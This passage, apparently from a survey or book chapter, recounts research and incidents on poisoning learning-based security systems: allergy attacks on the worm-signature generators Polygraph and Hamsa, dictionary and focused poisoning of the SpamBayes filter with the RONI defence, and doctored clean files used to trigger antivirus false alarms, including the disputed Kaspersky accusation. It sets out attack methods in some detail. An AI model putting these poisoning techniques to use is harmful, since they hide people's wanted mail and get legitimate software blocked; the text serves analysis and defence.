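Newsome and colleagues therefore proposed another attack, in which the worm includes features that occur together in a small share of normal requests. If each copy of the worm carries some of these features but never all of them, Polygraph learns to treat them all as signs of the worm. A normal request that contains all of them can then score higher than the worm, so no threshold will catch the worm without also blocking that request.

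The error depends on whether the affected requests are rare enough to stay within the false-positive limit. If they are, Polygraph blocks them along with the worm. If they are more common, it raises the threshold and misses every copy of the worm. An attacker could also choose the features to block a particular kind of request. Newsome and colleagues calculated when this attack would work and found that the attacker had a lot of room for error in guessing how common the features were.

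They suggested that a spammer could do something similar by putting words from job-offer letters into spam, so that a filter trained on it would block real offers. Two years later, other researchers tried a related idea on SpamBayes.

### Checking new rules against normal traffic

A person could inspect each rule before the system used it, but that would sacrifice the speed that automatic rules were meant to provide. Chung and Mok also warned that administrators would switch off a system if they had to keep checking its work.

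The automatic alternative is to test each new rule on stored normal traffic and discard it if it blocks too much. Polygraph did this, and so did Hamsa, a faster system from 2006. The check catches a rule that blocks every request from a popular browser. But most web traffic changes over time and differs greatly from one visitor to the next, and Chung and Mok argued in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, a paper in the conference volume of Kruegel, Lippmann and Clark (2007), that either makes the check fail.

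Chung and Mok used the news site CNN.com to show the effect of change. Many of its addresses included the date, so a rule against a future date would match almost nothing in the store and would pass the check. They collected the site's pages and links twice a day for three weeks in early 2007 and modelled a visitor who clicks on links at random. Before the date arrived, the rule did almost no harm. By 9 a.m. on that date, the visitor had a more than 6% chance of reaching a blocked page, and by noon on some days the chance was about 20%. If the store was a week old, the attacker could use seven dates at once, including some already in use, and the chance rose to between 25% and 30% as soon as the rules took effect.

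An attacker can exploit the variety in normal traffic by using many narrow rules instead of one broad one. Chung and Mok assumed that the system accepted any rule that blocked less than 1% of the stored traffic. Fifty rules against less popular CNN pages each passed this check, but together they gave a visitor a more than 25% chance of encountering a blocked page. With 100 rules, the chance was about 60%.

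Chung and Mok's most extreme case involved the identifiers that Google's website stored in its visitors' browsers. They got Polygraph and their own version of Hamsa to produce 256 rules, which blocked every request in their test data. Each rule matched only 0.33% to 0.47% of the identifiers, but together the rules matched all of them. The attacks ran on simulated traffic, so no real visitor to CNN or Google lost access.

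A fresher store or a stricter limit makes false alarms harder to cause but misses easier. With a limit of 0.01%, even 1,000 rules against CNN pages would have left the visitor with a less than 2% chance of meeting a blocked page. But an attacker can also put traffic into the store before he releases a worm, so that a correct rule against the worm seems to block normal requests and the system throws it away. A fresh store lets him do this at once, and a strict limit means he needs to plant less traffic.

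Chung and Mok thought false alarms were at least as serious a problem as misses. If the system finds no rule, the network is as exposed to the worm as it was before, but a bad rule does new damage until somebody finds and removes it.

### What became of automatic signatures

These attacks targeted research prototypes. Newsome and colleagues noted in *Paragraph* that no system for generating worm signatures automatically was yet in wide use, and none of the three studies reported an attack on a working network.

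Some researchers tried to make the learning harder to mislead. Hamsa stopped adding pieces to a rule once the rule blocked little enough normal traffic, so its rules contained fewer useless pieces. In the test where Polygraph missed 70% of new copies after 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5%. Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues then found a new attack on Hamsa and proposed a replacement, LISABETH, which they said resisted poisoning better. *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) examined the limits of the whole approach rather than a single system.

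Newsome and colleagues saw more promise in Vigilante's approach of watching a program while an attack takes control of it. Useless pieces that an attacker adds to a worm don't affect how the break-in works, so they are less likely to end up in the rule. But the vulnerable software has to run under observation, which slows it down, and a network with both Windows and Linux machines needs a separate detector for each.

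Automatic signatures also found a use in antivirus work, where programs derived them from large collections of malware files instead of live network traffic.

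## SpamBayes, 2008: hiding one wanted email

People had discussed turning a spam filter against its owner's wanted mail for years before Nelson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested it in 2008. Boing Boing's *bayesian spam rumina* (2004) described how a spammer could keep putting a chosen word in his spam until filters learned to treat it as a sign of spam, and how someone could target one particular person this way. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) noted a similar warning from Postini, a mail-filtering company, that users who correct a filter for letting spam through may train it to treat the ordinary words in that spam as bad. Nelson and colleagues tried two versions of the attack on SpamBayes. The broad version makes the filter useless, and the narrow one hides a single email while the rest of the mail arrives as usual.

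### From words to a verdict

SpamBayes starts with the raw score $P(w)$ of each word, which compares how often the word occurs in spam with how often it occurs in wanted mail. It then adjusts the score for rarity. If $N(w)$ training messages contain the word, the adjusted score is

$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

Here $x$ is the starting value and $s$ is its weight, counted in messages. The defaults are $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, according to lead researcher Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). A word that SpamBayes has seen hundreds of times keeps almost exactly its raw score.

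Suppose a mailbox has 2,500 wanted messages and 2,500 spam messages, and a word occurs in 50 of the wanted ones and 10 of the spam. The word's raw score is 0.004/(0.004 + 0.020), which is 0.17 after the adjustment. If an attacker adds 100 messages that contain the word and are labeled as spam, the word occurs in 110 of 2,600 spam messages. Its raw score rises to 0.0423/(0.0423 + 0.0200), or about 0.68, and the adjustment hardly changes that. The word now suggests spam instead of wanted mail, although the attacker supplied only 2% of the messages.

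The scores of rare words rise further. A company name that occurs in two wanted messages and no spam also starts at 0.17, but the same 100 messages raise its score to 0.97 because there is little earlier evidence to outweigh them.

To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent tests. For $n$ words,

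$$S = 1 - F_{2n}\Big(-2\sum \ln f(w)\Big), \qquad H = 1 - F_{2n}\Big(-2\sum \ln\big(1-f(w)\big)\Big)$$

$$I = \frac{1 + S - H}{2}$$

$F_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, which turns each sum into a probability. $S$ drops towards 0 when the message has many words typical of wanted mail, and $H$ drops towards 0 when it has many words typical of spam. SpamBayes labels the message "unsure" when the final score, $I$, is between the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9.

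When a message contains strong evidence of both kinds, $S$ and $H$ are both near 0 and $I$ is near 0.5. Peters (2003) explained on the project's mailing list, in *How low can you go?*, that the older way of combining scores gave absurdly confident answers in such cases, whether or not they were right. "Unsure" is a sensible answer to mixed evidence, but it lets an attacker get a wanted message out of the wanted class without making it look much like spam.

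### Correctly labelled spam

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over the headers. They also assumed that the victim always trained on the attack messages as spam. This is a cautious assumption, because a careful user would correctly label them that way. Even a user who trained only on the filter's mistakes might not be safe, since an attacker might be able to write messages that the current filter got wrong.

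Checking the training mail by hand would not help much either. Barreno, another member of the group, argued in the 2008 thesis *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* that only the most sophisticated users could tell whether a particular spam message would damage the filter.

Because the attacker can only add messages labelled as spam, false positives are the easiest error to cause. Each such message adds to the spam count of every word in it, which raises those words' spam scores. Later emails containing those words are then more likely to be classified as spam. This can hide wanted mail, but it gives the attacker no easy way to get an advertisement past the filter.

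Extra spam messages also have a small opposite effect, making every word they don't contain look slightly rarer in spam. In the mailbox above, a word the attacker left out that appears in 50 wanted and 10 spam messages would fall from 0.172 to 0.167.

Nelson later dropped the restriction and tested attack messages that a user had accepted as wanted mail. These messages, which he called pseudospam, had a spammer's usual headers but the text of ordinary correspondence. Before the attack, SpamBayes failed to recognise about 10% of that spammer's advertisements as spam. When pseudospam made up 1% of the training set, it failed on more than 80%, and other mail was hardly affected. Labelling the attack messages as wanted therefore produced misses instead of false alarms, with much the same access to the training data. Nelson found this attack less plausible than the others because it depends on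 users mistaking the messages for wanted mail, or not correcting the filter when it makes that mistake.

### Spam that contains a dictionary

Nelson and colleagues used two properties of the scoring rule to work out which words an attacker should include. Adding one word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word in it, and raising a word's score generally can't lower the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's future mail therefore does best to include every possible word. If he knows which email he wants to block, he only needs to include the words in that email.

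No message can contain every possible word, so for the broad attack the researchers used two word lists. One was an English spelling dictionary of 98,568 words. The other was the 90,000 most common words in a collection of postings from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, so it included slang and common misspellings.

The mail came from the TREC 2005 spam collection, which contains 92,189 messages and is built around emails from the energy company Enron that became public as court evidence. For the dictionary attacks, the researchers drew mailboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They trained SpamBayes on nine tenths of each mailbox plus the attack messages and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested every message.

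With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet list caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of wanted mail. In Nelson's rerun the figure was 37%, compared with 18% for the spelling dictionary and 19% for a shorter list of the 25,000 most common Usenet words. A simulated attack with every possible word reached 96%.

The attack was larger than the 1% figure implies, because each attack message contained an entire word list. At 204 messages, or 2% of the mailbox, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, and the spelling dictionary about 7 times as many. The attacker therefore supplied around 86% of all the words in the training set. SpamBayes ignores this imbalance because it counts how many messages contain a word, regardless of their length. A person or a simple program checking message sizes would probably notice the imbalance.

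In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from any one message. That would weaken the attack, though Nelson pointed out that an attacker could spread the word list over more messages. Fewer than 1% of the wanted messages in the TREC collection had over 5,000 words and other countable items. With a limit of 5,000, an attacker would need about 20 messages instead of one to send the spelling dictionary, and so could no longer do the same damage with 1% of the mail. But the collection's editors had removed many attachments, so real wanted mail may be longer and a limit might discard more of it.

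### When the user switches the filter off

Blocking a stranger's wanted mail earns a spammer nothing directly, but Nelson and colleagues expected the victim's reaction to get more spam read. Users who keep losing wanted mail may turn the filter off, which lets all the spam through. If they keep it on, they have to search the spam folder for missing messages and see the advertisements there.

SpamBayes' developers had assigned dollar costs to the errors such a user would weigh. Popiel (2002), in *defaults vs. chi-square*, quotes a test that assigned $10 to each blocked wanted message, $1 to each spam message let through and $0.20 to each "unsure". The table applies these costs to results from Barreno and colleagues, who used smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages. The figures are for 1,000 wanted messages and 1,000 spam messages.

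| Filter | Wanted mail blocked | Wanted mail unsure | Spam let through | Spam unsure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 25 | 26 | 180 | $67 |
| 1% poisoned, spelling dictionary | 120 | 230 | 0 | 16 | $1,249 |
| 1% poisoned, Usenet list | 240 | 290 | 0 | 9 | $2,460 |
| 1% poisoned, every word | 830 | 120 | 0 | 0 | $8,324 |
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | $1,000 |

With errors weighted this way, all three poisoned filters are worse than no filter, so it would be sensible for a user to switch one off. Until the user does, though, the spammer is worse off than before, because the poisoned filters caught at least 98% of spam and the clean filter caught only 80%.

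The attack therefore works for the spammer only if enough users stop using the filter, and none of these experiments involved users. Nelson and colleagues judged that most people would gain nothing from the filter once 1% of its training mail was poisoned. That seems likely for someone who loses a quarter of their wanted mail to the spam folder. But such a user might instead delete the training data and retrain the filter on older mail, which would undo the attack until the next batch of poisoned mail arrived.

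### Hiding a rival's bid

The narrower version, which the researchers called a focused attack, is meant to hide a particular email from the victim. Their example is a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing competing bids. He sends the customer spam containing words he expects in those bids, such as the names of rival companies, their products and their employees. If bids follow a common template, he can guess more of the text. The customer trains the filter on this spam, and when a rival's bid arrives, the words it shares with the spam raise its spam score.

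Unlike the spammer who uses a dictionary, this attacker needs the customer to keep trusting the filter. He also has no reason to affect other mail, so his messages can be about as short as ordinary ones.

The scoring rule explains why the attacker can succeed without knowing the whole email. Suppose ten words decide the verdict on a wanted message, and each scores 0.17. The attacker then gets some of these words into 100 spam messages in the mailbox of 5,000 described earlier. "Common" words had appeared in 50 wanted and 10 spam messages, and "rare" names had appeared in only two wanted messages.

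| Words the attacker guessed | Message score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | Wanted |
| Three common words | 0.07 | Wanted |
| Five common words | 0.24 | Unsure |
| All ten, all common | 0.84 | Unsure |
| Three rare names | 0.49 | Unsure |

Three rare names do more damage than five common words. The researchers' example of a bid suits the attack well because the names in a bid are likely to be rare in the customer's mail and easy for a competitor to guess.

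To test the attack, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 wanted emails at random as targets and used mailboxes of 5,000 messages. They simulated partial knowledge by giving the attacker a fixed chance of guessing each word in the target. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance per word, the verdict changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and a 50% chance per word, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

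Twenty targets is a small sample. If 12 out of 20 emails change class, the true share for similar mail could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The size of the larger attack is also unclear, because the paper describes 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.

The effect was much stronger in later runs. Barreno divided one mailbox of 10,000 messages into ten parts and attacked the same 20 targets in ten rounds, leaving a different part out of the training set each time. That gave 200 trials but only 20 different emails. When the attacker knew half of a target's words, the filter no longer classified any of the targets as wanted, and it classified 75% as spam. Nelson reported that 101 attack messages, or 1% of the mailbox, were enough to make the filter misclassify the target as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time.

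Nelson gave two reasons for the difference. The attacker now knew a fixed share of each target's words, rather than a share that varied by chance, and every target had more than 100 words. He considered the new set-up more accurate, but it leaves out short emails, which may be harder to hide. The original paper also doesn't make clear whether its 32% includes "unsure" verdicts, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

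The difference between spam and unsure matters a lot to the contractor. Barreno and colleagues reported the verdicts separately for 35 focused attacks, again with 1% of the training mail poisoned and mailboxes of about 1,000 messages.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Wanted | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| 50% | 6% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
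| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

An attacker who guesses 30% of a target email's words keeps most targets out of the wanted class, but only about one in twenty is classified as spam. The customer will still see the bid if his mail program leaves unsure messages in the inbox, but he will probably miss it if the program moves them to a folder he rarely opens. To send most targets to spam, the attacker needs to know well over half the words, which is realistic for a form letter but much harder for a personal message.

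### Rejecting training messages that do harm

The Berkeley group proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests each new message before the filter learns from it. RONI trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then compares how they classify a set of test messages with known labels. If the new message causes many more errors, RONI leaves it out of the training set.

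In a first trial, Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 20 messages and test sets of 50. Training on a dictionary message reduced the number of wanted messages delivered correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. RONI could therefore separate the two perfectly, although the gap was not very wide. Barreno and colleagues later used training and test sets of 100 messages each and judged every candidate against the normal variation among harmless ones. RONI again rejected every dictionary message.

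Focused attacks mostly got past RONI. It removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker guessed 10% of the target email's words, and 25% when he guessed all of them. Even in the second case, the remaining attack messages caused the filter to classify 66% of the target emails as spam and another 13% as unsure.

A dictionary message raises the score of almost every word, so the damage shows up in any sample of wanted mail, while a focused message raises the scores of words from one future email. RONI could detect that damage reliably only if its test set contained something similar to the rival's bid, and the defender doesn't know which email the attacker is targeting. RONI caught somewhat more of the attack messages when the attacker guessed more words, probably because those messages overlapped more with other mail.

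RONI also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. It wrongly rejected about 3% of ordinary training messages. The resulting filter recognised more spam, 87% instead of 80%, but it blocked 0.3% of wanted mail, where the original had blocked almost none. At the developers' prices, the cost for 2,000 messages would rise from $67 to about $81. That increase of about $14 is small compared with an attack that could cost over $1,000, but RONI does little to protect someone who fears losing one particular email. Training also took about a hundred times as long in the researchers' unoptimised version, and they warned that RONI might reject a new kind of spam just because it looked unlike the old kinds.

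### Why new thresholds didn't save the filter

The other defence Nelson and colleagues tried was to reset the thresholds after a dictionary attack. This kept wanted mail out of the spam class but left almost all the spam classed as "unsure".

The researchers trained SpamBayes on half the mail, poisoned messages included, and used the other half to choose the thresholds. One version of the rule set the upper threshold at the score with 19 spam messages below it for every wanted message above it, and the lower threshold at the score with 19 wanted messages above it for every spam message below it.

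This did not work because poisoning raised the scores of wanted mail more than those of spam, which already scored close to 1 and had little room to rise. An upper threshold set above nearly all the wanted mail therefore also had to be above most of the spam.

With the defence, users would no longer lose wanted mail to the spam folder, but they would have to sort through almost all the spam themselves. The spammer would therefore get part of what he wanted even with the filter still on.

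### Did spammers use these attacks?

*Availability Attack Case Study*, a chapter in a 2019 book by members of the group, lists other programs that learned in the same way: the filter in Mozilla's Thunderbird mail program, the learning part of SpamAssassin, and BogoFilter. The researchers didn't test the attacks on these programs. SpamAssassin also uses hand-written rules, so a poisoned word score would probably have less influence on its final decision. Kaspersky later tried to block one company's mail by poisoning a neural filter, which learns differently.

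There is little evidence that spammers deliberately poisoned filters at the time. Mason thought the dictionary attack was very similar to one in a 2004 technical report and said he hadn't seen spammers use it in the four years since. Nelson reproduced four emails that his colleagues had received between 2006 and 2010, each a long string of unrelated words. He suspected that some were attempts at poisoning, but the group had not seen enough such messages to affect a large service such as Gmail. A focused attack would be harder to find, since it needs only a modest number of messages to one victim, who may never learn that an email is missing.

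## Antivirus companies, 2009 to 2015: clean files made to look infected

Antivirus companies took many of their labels for harmful files from each other, so one company's mistake could spread to a dozen rival products. From about 2009 somebody exploited this by sending the companies harmless programs altered to look infected, and several companies then blocked the unaltered originals. In 2015 two former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a large Russian antivirus company, accused it of running such a campaign. Kaspersky denied it, and no published evidence establishes who was responsible.

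### Why rivals relied on each other

*Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a blog post by Kaspersky's competitor ESET, says a virus laboratory received tens of thousands of files a day. Antivirus companies therefore automated much of the work and shared the rest. They licensed each other's scanning engines and exchanged malware samples. They also supplied their engines to VirusTotal and in return received new samples submitted there, as VirusTotal's *Maintaining a healthy community* (2016) explains. If only some engines flagged a file, VirusTotal could send it to the companies whose engines seemed to have missed it.

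According to Kaspersky Lab's *On the way to better testing*, antivirus companies, including Kaspersky, had scanned suspicious files with each other's engines for years. If ten engines identify a file as the same kind of malware, that is useful evidence for an analyst starting to examine it.

An automatic system creates a risk when it treats a rival's verdict as correct. Suppose one company wrongly flags a harmless file. A second company copies the verdict, a third sees two companies in agreement, and a fourth sees three. The mistake looks better supported each time, although nobody has examined the file again.

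Product tests rewarded this behaviour. Magazines liked to advertise tests with a million samples, and testers who couldn't check that many often counted a file as malware if enough engines flagged it. ESET mentioned one test in which four detections were enough. If four companies wrongly flagged the same clean file in such a test, every company that correctly left it unflagged could appear to have missed malware.

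### Ten harmless files

A German computer magazine tested how widely a false detection would spread among antivirus engines. It created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 engines flagged the file. The results came out at a security conference in October 2009.

Kaspersky then ran a larger version. Its staff created 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal repeatedly over several days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten, as many as 14 of them flagging the same file. Magnus Kalkuhl, a senior analyst, presented the result to journalists in Moscow in January 2010 and gave them the files to test.

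Fourteen was the maximum, and ESET thought the figure overstated the problem. Several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. At least one had called them "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner. Kaspersky accepted that heuristics (general rules about what malware tends to look like) had probably caused some of the detections.

The ten programs that Kaspersky did not falsely flag could have helped show whether other engines were copying its verdicts or relying on their own heuristics. If those engines had flagged these ten much less often than the programs Kaspersky did flag, its verdicts would probably have caused the difference. But Kaspersky's account gives no results for these ten, so the experiment shows that false verdicts spread, but not how much of that was due to copying.

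Better evidence came by accident a few weeks later, in March 2010, when the Spanish company Panda Security published a harmless file that let customers check their connection to its servers. Panda's own product flagged the file on purpose. On 20 March, Kaspersky's engine began to identify it as Bredolab, an unrelated family of malware. Six more engines had flagged the file by the end of March, 14 by the end of April and 22 by the middle of May.

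Of those 22 engines, 14 also called the file Bredolab. Separate companies might each find an unfamiliar file suspicious, but they would be unlikely to choose the same wrong name independently. Some of the 22 were sister products from one company, so there were fewer than 22 separate decisions. Kaspersky, which had complained of copying, had started this chain of false verdicts by mistake. It removed its detection by early June, after Panda wrote about it.

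### Dr.Web's two files

Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test more than three years earlier. Dr.Web sent two slightly modified harmless files to antivirus testing laboratories and told them the files were clean. The laboratories soon reported that seven products had flagged the files. A week later, half of the products flagged them.

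Unlike Kaspersky, Dr.Web never labelled its files as malicious, so the first seven detections can't have been copied from it. The later ones may have been copied from the first seven, or may have come from companies that received the files during the week and made the same mistake independently. Sharov took the result as proof that many products copied the leading ones, but his account lacks the engine names and dates needed to check this.

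### Doctored copies of real programs

Nobody depended on the files in these tests, so blocking them could harm few people. The attacks that companies reported in the following years involved programs that people used. Attackers altered copies of those programs so that antivirus systems would class them as malicious, and the resulting detections also matched the genuine programs.

The antivirus systems made the same kind of error as Autograph, which wrote rules against worm traffic without checking which part of it was harmful. An altered program is mostly identical to the original, so an automatic system that bases its detection rule on the shared parts will block both.

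Microsoft published the fullest account, *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013). On 7 March 2013, the company's antivirus software began to flag three harmless programs: a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours, then discovered that hundreds of doctored files had entered its systems the day before.

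Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's antimalware research, told Reuters in April 2015 that it took him about six hours to find the cause. The antivirus program had quarantined the genuine printer software because it closely resembled a file that Microsoft had already ruled malicious. That file turned out to be a legitimate one into which somebody had inserted bad code.

His team kept finding more. Batchelder and Jia (2013) counted about 300 altered copies of harmless programs between 6 March and 12 April in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*. A second series began on 29 April and had reached about 2,000 files by October. Most files in the second series were junk that had never been a working program, so Reuters' later description of thousands of altered good files slightly oversimplifies. No file from either series had turned up on ordinary users' computers.

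Other companies often passed the files on and added their own detections, and one of Microsoft's partners produced a false alarm from a detection it had copied. Two of the files reached the August 2013 test collection of AV-Test, a German laboratory that compares antivirus products, so a product could have lost marks for correctly ignoring them.

A Microsoft report that Secure Hunter (2014) republished describes another doctored file in December 2013. The file raised the share of customers affected by incorrect detections to about one in 100,000, from a usual level closer to one in a million.

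Three other companies gave less detailed accounts. Staff at Avast, a Czech company with a popular free antivirus program, found many doctored network drivers, with separate copies for different languages. A computer needs its network driver to connect, so blocking the real one could cut the computer off from the update that would fix the error, as happened in McAfee's 2010 accident. Avast's chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, didn't tell Reuters how many customers, if any, lost a driver.

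At AVG, another maker of free antivirus software, the bad samples came in waves, usually four a year for about four years. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, formerly its chief technology officer, said the last wave arrived at the start of 2013. The waves ended after AVG added filters to screen for such files and improved its detection engine.

Kaspersky reported that it was a victim as well. In November 2012 its products flagged three genuine programs: the client for the game shop Steam, the game centre of the Russian internet company Mail.ru and the Chinese messaging program QQ. Eugene Kaspersky (2015), in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources*, wrote that his company had received several dozen slightly modified copies of these programs over the preceding months and had stored them as malware. The false alarms began when the programs' makers released updates, which the system classified as malicious because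 they resembled the stored copies.

All four accounts come from companies that had blocked legitimate software and might have preferred to blame an attacker. Microsoft's account is the most convincing because its staff presented dates, counts and example files to competitors at a technical conference in 2013, well before anyone publicly accused Kaspersky. The Avast and AVG accounts each rest on what one executive told a reporter. Kaspersky declined to give Reuters copies of the files it had received.

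### Why false alarms suited the attacker

False alarms damage paying customers' trust in an antivirus company. VirusTotal (2015) pointed out that they also burden the blocked program's support staff, who have to answer the complaints. Antivirus companies could also lose awards because of false alarms. In *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015), Virus Bulletin noted that many otherwise good products had failed its comparative tests because they blocked too many legitimate files or emails.

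Making a rival miss malware would be less attractive as sabotage than causing false alarms, because customers would be slower to notice and it would mainly benefit whoever wrote the malware.

A deliberately caused false alarm also looks like an ordinary mistake. Antivirus products raise false alarms for many reasons, and companies often correct them after only a few customers have noticed. Security executives told Reuters that this made the damage from deliberate attacks hard to assess. Batchelder and Jia searched three months of Microsoft's records for signs that somebody had used its products against a chosen program, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

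If the aim was to punish companies for copying, false alarms would also do that. A company that automatically followed its rivals would block the genuine program for its own customers, a mistake that examining the file carefully would make less likely.

But a false alarm doesn't prove that the attacker wanted one. Batchelder and Jia assumed that the people behind both series of files were looking for weaknesses in Microsoft's automatic systems, and they treated a deliberate attack on a chosen program as a future danger. The printer error may therefore have been a side effect of a test. According to Eugene Kaspersky, some participants at a private meeting of antivirus companies in 2013 suggested that a powerful attacker was studying antivirus products to hide malware from them. In that case, the false alarms would have been a step towards causing misses.

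### The accusation against Kaspersky

On 14 August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees that the company had secretly caused false alarms in rivals' antivirus products for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets. They also said Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller companies he thought were copying his product and partly to gain market share.

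The former employees said researchers had spent weeks or months at a time studying how rival products detected malware, and that Kaspersky's engineers then doctored common programs and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal. They said Microsoft made a good target because many smaller companies followed its verdicts. They declined to describe any particular attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case.

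In a statement the same day, Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said such attacks were unethical and illegal. It distinguished the alleged campaign from its 2010 experiment, which it had made public and which used files that were useless to anyone. That distinction is fair, although the experiment may not have been entirely harmless. ESET pointed to a report that at least two products had afterwards flagged a simple program built with the same software tools.

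Two weeks later, Reuters published extracts from emails that it attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. In one, from July 2009, he accused AVG of poaching his staff and wrote of a growing desire to "smack them with their falses". In another, from October 2009, he mentioned a trick his company had used on a competitor in China in 2002 and 2003.

A former employee identified the competitor as Jiangmin, then one of China's biggest antivirus companies. A Chinese expert who had worked with both companies said Kaspersky had faked some of its own detections so that Jiangmin would copy them and cause trouble for its customers. Jiangmin's general manager declined to comment. Kaspersky Lab (2015) answered that the emails "may not be legitimate" and that Reuters had taken supposed statements out of context.

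If the emails are genuine, they show that Eugene Kaspersky wanted to cause false alarms at AVG and believed his company had done something similar before. Reuters acknowledged that they don't show anyone carried out the plan. AVG's waves of bad samples came during the period that the former employees described as the campaign's height, but the timing fits any other attacker equally well. The waves ended shortly before Microsoft's trouble began, so it isn't clear that one group was behind both.

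The arguments in Kaspersky's favour also have weaknesses. Sharov doubted that his competitor had done it, and he questioned why the story appeared just as relations between Russia and the United States were getting worse. He also argued that a company that analysed every file itself would never fall for such a trick. Yet the trick worked on Microsoft, which had large collections of known clean files and checked new detections before release. Kaspersky's own losses in 2012 would count against the accusation, but the company is the only source for what caused them.

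Nobody else named a culprit. Vlcek suspected well-equipped malware writers who "wanted to have some fun". Batchelder told his staff not to look for the people responsible because he thought repairing systems "based on trust" was more important. The companies at the 2013 meeting considered whether another antivirus company was to blame, but Kaspersky later told Reuters it believed none was. The journalist Jane McCallion wrote in ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* that there was no proof either way, but her gut feeling was that Kaspersky hadn't done it.

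### How the companies responded

Microsoft changed its automatic systems to look for doctored copies of harmless programs and to use only narrow detections against them, so that a detection for the copy would not also match the original. It also stopped giving a file extra weight because other companies had flagged it, and asked companies that shared samples to confirm where the samples came from.

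Companies use broad detections because they also catch new variants of known malware, which a narrow detection for one exact file would miss. Microsoft limited these misses by using narrow detections only for files that looked doctored. If an attacker could make real malware look doctored, though, its later variants might be more likely to escape detection.

In 2015 VirusTotal started to collect lists of genuine files from large software makers. When an engine flagged one of these files, VirusTotal told the engine's maker and marked the file so that other companies could ignore the verdict. In the first week, with files from Microsoft alone, the project corrected more than 6,000 false alarms.

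The project was open only to very large developers, so it protected the programs whose loss would affect the most people. It didn't protect a small company's only product, which a rival might want blocked. It also didn't cover a new version until the developer had added it to the list, and Kaspersky's false alarms in 2012 had begun with new versions.

In May 2016 VirusTotal warned antivirus companies not to copy each other's detections without checking them. It also cut off companies that used its results without contributing an engine of their own, though companies that contributed could still copy detections. Executives quoted in Reuters' *Software security suffers as upstarts lose access to virus data* (2016) said some security companies had relied completely on other companies' verdicts. Analysts and executives expected some of the excluded companies to block more legitimate software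 and miss more malware, at least for a while.

By 2015, security executives were telling Reuters that false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies were less willing to accept a competitor's verdict. They offered no figures, and nobody knows whether the attackers stopped, so the improvement might be due as much to fewer attacks as to better defences.

### Did engines go on copying?

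Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, looked for copying by studying the order in which engines changed their verdicts. They had VirusTotal scan about 14,000 files every day for more than a year. An engine that regularly changes its verdict soon after another does may be copying it. The researchers found five groups of engines that changed their verdicts together and concluded that copying was widespread in the industry.

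Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, questioned how much copying explains. They had about 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016, covering 93 engines. For each pair of engines $i$ and $j$, they calculated the agreement $D_{ij}$, the share of files scanned by both on which the two gave the same verdict. They then tried to rebuild the whole table of agreements from a small number of groups:

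$$D_{ij} \approx \sum_{k} r_{k,i}\, r_{k,j}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is the strength of engine $i$'s tie to group $k$. Two engines with strong ties to the same group should agree often, as they would if one copied the other, one licensed the other's technology, or the same company made both. If such direct links caused most of the agreement, a few groups would reproduce the table well. Joyce and colleagues found that direct links explained less of the agreement than earlier researchers had thought, and that the relationships between engines changed considerably over time.

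The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Engines can agree because they copy each other or because they are all right about the same malware. Joyce and colleagues had only one scan of each file, so they could measure agreement but not which engine changed its verdict first. Zhu and colleagues could see the order of changes, but two engines may change their verdicts one after the other because they received the same new information.

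Both studies relied on collections of malware, where most detections are correct, and neither measured how often a false verdict on a harmless program still spreads from one company to the next. That rate also matters for detectors trained on these verdicts. In 2025 one group showed that induced antivirus labels could make such a detector flag a harmless Android app as malicious.

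## Gmail and other webmail: false votes on what is spam

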